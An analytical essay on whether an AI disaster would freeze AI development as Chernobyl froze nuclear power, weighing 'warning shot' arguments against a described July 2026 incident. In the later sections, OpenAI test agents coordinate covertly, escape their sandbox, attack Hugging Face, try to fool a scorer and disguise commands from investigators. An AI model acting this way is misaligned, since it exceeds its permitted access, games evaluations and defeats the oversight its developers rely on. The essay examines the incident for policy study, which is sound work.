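Chernobyl supports CNAS's claim better, though cheap fuel complicates that case too. Saudi Arabia tripled its oil output in the months before the accident, and the price of oil collapsed. *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power*, from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, notes that cheap natural gas has more recently closed several American reactors.

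The fossil fuel industry also took advantage of the fear. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that its donations to members of Congress rose after Chernobyl and that the same member tended to vote against nuclear power more often after receiving them, a pattern absent before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often but did not become more vocal about other public safety issues, so general concern for safety probably does not explain the change. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that public fear does more to stop a technology when a rival industry is ready to exploit that fear. AI has opponents among the workers it may replace, but it has no rival with the oil companies' money, and AI companies can pay for their own lobbyists.

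### Countries that kept building

Nuclear policies differed widely after Chernobyl. Italy closed its plants, while Japan and South Korea kept building at a substantial rate. Sweden had voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but most of its reactors were still running then. Finland halted construction, but in 2005 it began building the first of a new type of European reactor. Csereklyei found no clear relationship between a capital's distance from Chernobyl and how long the accident held back construction in that country, which suggests that fallout alone does not explain the differences.

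In her undergraduate thesis, *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development*, Mattsson (2014) looked for explanations by comparing West Germany with France and Japan, and Spain with Ukraine and South Korea. She concluded that accidents caused lasting reversals mainly where nuclear power had become an issue between political parties. She also found that a country's dependence on imported energy and how centralized its government was mattered. Six countries are too few to settle the question, but her account fits the larger studies, in which democracies cut back most. However, those democracies also already had the most reactors, and so the least need for more. France was getting 65 to 70% of its electricity from nuclear power by the mid-1980s, and its later slowdown may have had little to do with Chernobyl.

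The freeze on nuclear power has also begun to ease. *AI energy reckoning renews nuclear debate 40 years after Chernobyl* (Combs) reports a Gallup poll from spring 2026 in which 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share in 13 years, although 53% opposed building reactors in their own area. Part of the reason is the electricity that AI data centres consume. Constellation Energy and Microsoft plan to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Local campaigners have petitioned the regulator to stop the restart.

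Nuclear power's recovery will not reassure an AI company. The United States went about thirty years without starting a new reactor, and AI changes so fast that a company could lose its position during a freeze of even three years.

### What the nuclear operators did next

After Three Mile Island, American operators concluded that an accident at any one plant could close all of them. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which later became the model for the international operators' association. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately among the chief executives, which embarrasses those whose plants are badly run. Those plants also cost more to insure, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes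 the grades into account when setting premiums. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law makes all the operators share the bill.

American reactors ran at about 60% of their potential output until 1985 and at 90% by 2000, according to Poberejsky and Gex. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, along with federal regulators and the deregulation of electricity markets. The operators kept their existing plants running, but the improvements did not bring new orders, and the industry still stopped growing. The operators' response also counts against the view that only mass death produces serious reform, since nobody died at Three Mile Island.

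In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 article for Live Science, Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies follow the nuclear industry's example. He calls the companies hostages of one another. He warns that an accident at one could discredit the rest, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. But he also warns that if one releases a dangerous model, the others may feel compelled to follow, which pushes them all towards recklessness. American utilities mainly faced the first of these pressures. Most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they risked little by showing one another their mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn things the rival could copy.

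A mutual insurer might avoid part of this problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that competition for market share and founders' overconfidence weaken the incentive to prevent one. He proposes that a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, cover a few major developers against catastrophes, and thinks this is unlikely unless the law requires such insurance. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his account of the weak incentives is plausible even if one rejects his proposal.

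Membership would also be a problem for an AI version of INPO. Every American reactor needs a federal licence, so no operator could escape the consequences of another's accident by staying out of INPO, but an AI developer in another country could ignore an American equivalent. AI companies may also hope that the public will blame the company responsible for an accident and move to its competitors, as passengers do with airlines. Nuclear operators could not count on that. The more an AI accident looks like one company's negligence, the less reason its rivals have to fund mutual inspection.

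### Why AI would be harder to freeze

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and develops quickly. Hatz replies that the differences can also be informative. In this case, most of them make a general freeze less likely.

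A government can close a reactor but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded and copied. Training the most capable models, however, requires enormous data centres, which need land, electricity and permits. Opponents can fight these data centres much as they fought reactors. A backlash could therefore stop the next generation of frontier AI while leaving existing models in use.

Nuclear power also had an easy substitute. When a reactor closed, customers got the same electricity from coal or gas and noticed at most a higher bill. A hospital or software company that had reorganized its work around AI would notice its absence on the first day. Rapid adoption gives AI more defenders than reactors had, although it also exposes more people to an accident.

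Militaries also want AI. Tangermann cites reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude to select targets in the war with Iran, and the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has promised to "accelerate like hell". The American and Soviet navies kept building nuclear submarines after both accidents, which suggests that governments might also keep developing military AI after a civilian disaster.

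Rivalry between states weakens CNAS's argument. CNAS fears a freeze because China would gain from it, but politicians who share that fear have a strong reason not to impose one. In the 1980s a Western government could give up new reactors without any obvious benefit to an enemy. An AI freeze would require voters angry enough to make politicians accept a risk that both parties in Washington take seriously.

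### A public that is already hostile

In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. CNAS's comparison depends on AI having similar public support to lose. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Smaller incidents had alarmed people by then, including an AI system's intrusion into an Australian government health website, but nothing on the scale of Chernobyl had happened.

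So the public can become hostile to AI without a disaster, and that hostility has not been enough to cause a freeze. Public opinion may matter less than CNAS thinks. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still use it every day and vote on other issues, and they may want it to slow down without wanting to be rid of it. Alternatively, a disaster may be what would make people who already distrust AI care enough to vote on it, in which case it would need to change few minds. The history of nuclear power can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because public opinion and the economics of reactors turned bad in the same decade.

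People who want a pause in AI development, or a slowdown like the one Hinton favors, would welcome much of what CNAS fears. They dispute its view that the lost benefits would outweigh the danger avoided. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline of nuclear power after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn against taking the figure literally, and it leaves out accidents that the unbuilt reactors might have had. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can accept that estimate and still want a pause.

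Makarin and colleagues also found that democracies that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running past the planned retirement dates, and that the old ones were more likely to have accidents. This should worry supporters of a pause more than the previous finding, because a freeze on new AI models could similarly leave people relying on older models with known faults. Supporters could reply that old reactors remain as powerful as ever, whereas old AI models are less capable than their successors would have been, and so less able to cause the catastrophe they fear.

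## Objections to waiting for a warning shot, tested on an OpenAI incident of July 2026

Some of the sharpest objections to waiting for a warning shot come from people who support a pause in AI development. They doubt that the public would recognize such an event as a warning, or that recognizing it would lead to useful policies. These doubts can be checked against a real case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

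### Elmore and Gwern

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) calls it callous to hope for the disasters that AI safety work is supposed to prevent. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and has often heard allies say they just have to hope for warning shots. Her moral objection applies to wishing for a disaster, not to predicting one. The executive in Russell's story could be right about how governments behave and still be wrong to call a disaster the best case. The objection also has less force against someone who hopes for an event that frightens people but hurts nobody.

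Elmore's practical objection is that an event warns only people who already know what it would mean. Suppose an AI system controlling intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update, lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some people doubt the finding, and others debate whether doctors should have kept such ill patients alive. The next such event worries people less, because they think they have heard it before.

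By contrast, the release of ChatGPT did work as a warning for Elmore, who had thought for years about whether a machine could use language like a person and what it would mean if one did. Elmore quit a job in another field and started PauseAI US within months.

The hospital story is deliberately confusing, since the system kills in many places and in many ways. A single blackout that investigators traced to one company's model would be easier to understand. Elmore also leads an organization that does the kind of public persuasion the argument recommends. The advice is still sound, even if the story is extreme, because such persuasion would be useful without a disaster.

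A reader replied to Elmore by quoting an objection from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. Gwern was commenting on "Sydney", the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to can call the event a minor bug and patch it. A person who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising only to be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing. Early attempts at deception or escape will also look clumsy. People laughed at Sydney's threats because they knew the chatbot could not carry them out.

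Gwern adds that harmless near misses can make people bolder. This is usually called normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated violations or near misses because nothing bad has followed yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain why NASA kept flying the space shuttle after finding damage to the seals on its boosters, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Gwern thinks most complex accidents have a history like this, which is why investigators find so many ignored warnings afterwards.

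But some near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and Three Mile Island, have made people more careful. In both cases the people who had to act could easily imagine themselves as the next victims.

### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

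- **Likely:** the event is plausible enough that it may actually happen.
- **Timely:** it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** people feel its effects or are shocked by them.
- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough for society to experience a single moment of alarm.
- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what people had thought possible.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
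- **Producing backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
- **Policy response ready:** well-placed advocates already have a workable proposal.

The researchers doubt that a pandemic started with AI's help would meet all of these, however many people it killed. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and even knowing a pandemic's origin would not show whether AI had helped start it. The AI company might have no record of the relevant conversations, or might hide them. Governments would be busy with the disease while AI development continued. Many people would also want AI to help design vaccines and detect the next outbreak, so the pandemic could become a reason to speed AI up.

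An attack on infrastructure, such as the blackout Hinton predicts, would be easier to trace to AI, and the public would feel it more directly. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021, Americans queued for petrol, although the attackers had reached only the billing systems. But such attacks have been growing for years and experts have long warned about them, so the next one may not surprise anyone. People might direct their anger at the foreign state behind the attack, and companies would promote AI as the best defence against further AI attacks.

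The list is stricter than past cases justify, since governments acted on the ozone hole even though it caused no sudden injuries. The backlash condition also reflects its creators' aim of stopping development. Someone who only wants mandatory safety tests wouldn't need the public to be hostile to AI itself. The requirement that the event be unexpected is also hard to reconcile with Elmore's advice to prepare people, unless people know in advance what such an event would mean but are still surprised when it happens.

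### What happened at Hugging Face

*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published by Fortune on 22 July, describes what other sources call the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. It disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release.

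OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. Yet about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The first reports said that the agents were after the answers to their test. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside investigators, had assumed the same. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, explains that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the scorer made no such check,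 so the effort gained the agents nothing. A week after Cotra's team published its findings, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) still gave the original explanation. Elmore would expect this, although here the first reports were wrong only about the motive.

The known harm was small. The attack injured nobody and interrupted no essential service. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, according to its statement in Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. It found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other services and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

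### The signs OpenAI missed

Events inside OpenAI before the attack partly support Gwern. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff fixed the faults they knew about, and testing resumed. Within days the agents were preparing to attack Hugging Face.

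The decision of 27 June fits Gwern's description well, since staff saw something alarming but no serious harm, and carried on. The July decision looks more like a failure to pass on information. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their position was much like that of the staff at Chernobyl, who never learned what had caused the earlier accident at Leningrad.

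Contrary to what Gwern's argument would predict, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world rather than presenting it as a fault in one test environment. Outsiders disagreed more. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that he strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing lab. Cotra compared the attack with the cheating seen in AI agents six months earlier and felt that it was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. Williams and Cotra could agree on every fact and still draw these different conclusions, which is what Gwern meant.

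Most of the first people to call the attack a warning had expected one. Marius Hobbhahn, who told Fortune it should be a "wake-up call", runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Peter Wallich, who called it "a clear warning shot", had worked for the British government's AI Security Institute. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who had read about the danger for years and found some of the arguments convincing says the incident made it feel real for the first time. The post illustrates Elmore's view well, since years of reading had prepared the writer to understand the event, but it is weak evidence about people who had never read such arguments.

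### How the incident scores on the eight conditions

The grades below are the author's own, not those of the researchers who drew up the list.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Probably pass | Companies can still restrain their agents, but Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company |
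| Visceral | Fail | It hurt nobody and did not disrupt ordinary life |
| Sudden | Pass | Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission came within a week |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | Researchers had predicted something like it, but its scale surprised even an investigator |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI identified its own models |
| Producing backlash | Uncertain | It prompted a proposed ban, but also calls for more AI for defence |
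| Policy response ready | Partial | A relevant bill existed, but too few members of Congress supported it |

The incident did best on attribution, the condition on which a pandemic would do worst. That was partly luck, because the company responsible had detailed records and chose to publish much of what it found. The incident did worst on the condition that a large disaster would meet most easily.

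The backlash was weak partly because the victim's chief executive, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, wanted open models that would not refuse to help defenders. He told Kahn and Forlini that restricted commercial models often refuse because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. His company had to use a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and would then have to help defend the organizations that could no longer use them.

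### What followed, and what merely came later

The incident's clearest consequence was OpenAI's own response. The company quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The incident was not the only reason for OpenAI's tighter safeguards, which the company attributes partly to the capabilities of its next model, Astra. The pause did not last, and by November OpenAI had released a successor to Astra, as it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

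In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack as an example of the danger, though they had not written the bill in response to it. Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) points out that the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack. The bill would require developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records and keep the technical ability to slow down or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and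 Moran introduce bill*. Two weeks later, Lieu said in an interview that further hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent, according to a summary in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed* (2026).

The bill soon stalled. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post summarizing a New York Times report, Lieu could not find enough support, and a senior House chairman expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year.

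The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, is less closely connected to the attack. According to Sanders and Casar, it would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The announcement mentioned Hugging Face, but Sanders' office also cited incidents at Anthropic and Meta, MeriTalk reported. After the attack in July, Casar had asked for mandatory testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. Six weeks later he proposed a ban, so his demands grew while the evidence accumulated. By early December Congress had passed neither bill.

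The incident's effect on President Trump is harder to establish. His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. But on 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as AP reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Other AI incidents and a midterm election campaign had come in between, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the Hugging Face incident changed his tone.

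The Trump administration had begun to intervene before July. Kahn and Forlini date the shift to April, when Anthropic presented Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed national security officials. In June Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licences, but the same week the government imposed temporary export controls on Anthropic's models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident might not bring regulation by itself but added to a series of such moments. His account fits the record better than the idea of a single decisive shock.

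### What a window for policy requires

Political scientists have long argued that shocks can make policies possible that had no chance before. Stefan Torges, replying to Elmore, described the theory of critical junctures, in which a shock disturbs settled arrangements and temporarily makes lasting change possible. He gave ChatGPT as an example but conceded that little of the policy-making it set off had lasted. Another reader pointed to Thomas Birkland's research on focusing events. *Preparing for a warning shot*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that governments find it much easier to respond to a failure they have seen than to act on a forecast.

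This answers Gwern better than it answers Elmore, because Torges also thinks that using such a window takes a lot of groundwork. In the political scientist John Kingdon's model, a window opens when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. In July 2026 the United States had the problem and the proposal but lacked favourable politics. Europe already had the AI Act, but it largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the attack, according to Parekh.

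Preparation can also serve bad policies. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it. Their policy had little to do with the cause of the attacks.

One way to reduce the problem Gwern identified is to decide before an event what will count as a warning. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write down their reasons for believing a frontier model does not threaten national security before they release it. Any event that weakens one of those reasons would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency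 could investigate the cause and order changes at every relevant company. The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the Hugging Face incident, though Ortega acknowledges that it could in principle extend to models used inside a company. OpenAI has since adopted a narrow rule of this kind for itself. For the most severe alerts, its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

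Reporting is of limited use unless someone then finds out what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) bases its approach on aviation and health care, where investigators collect data on near misses as well as accidents. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. It had already documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has an interest in the proposal because it raised commitments of about $71 million in 2026 for work that includes such investigations.

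The outside review of the July attack fell well short of this. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The period under review ended on 13 July, although the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

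If Anyone Builds It doubts that even a thorough investigation could explain an AI failure as engineers explain a plane crash, because developers do not understand their models' internal workings. The July inquiries explained more than that suggests. OpenAI found that unauthorized messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and suspects that they originated in training other agents to cooperate. But the investigators relied heavily on the agents' own transcripts, and in about 7% of those they studied, an agent had disguised a command it ran. The forensic records that Lieu and Moran want companies to preserve will be reliable only if the agents cannot alter them.
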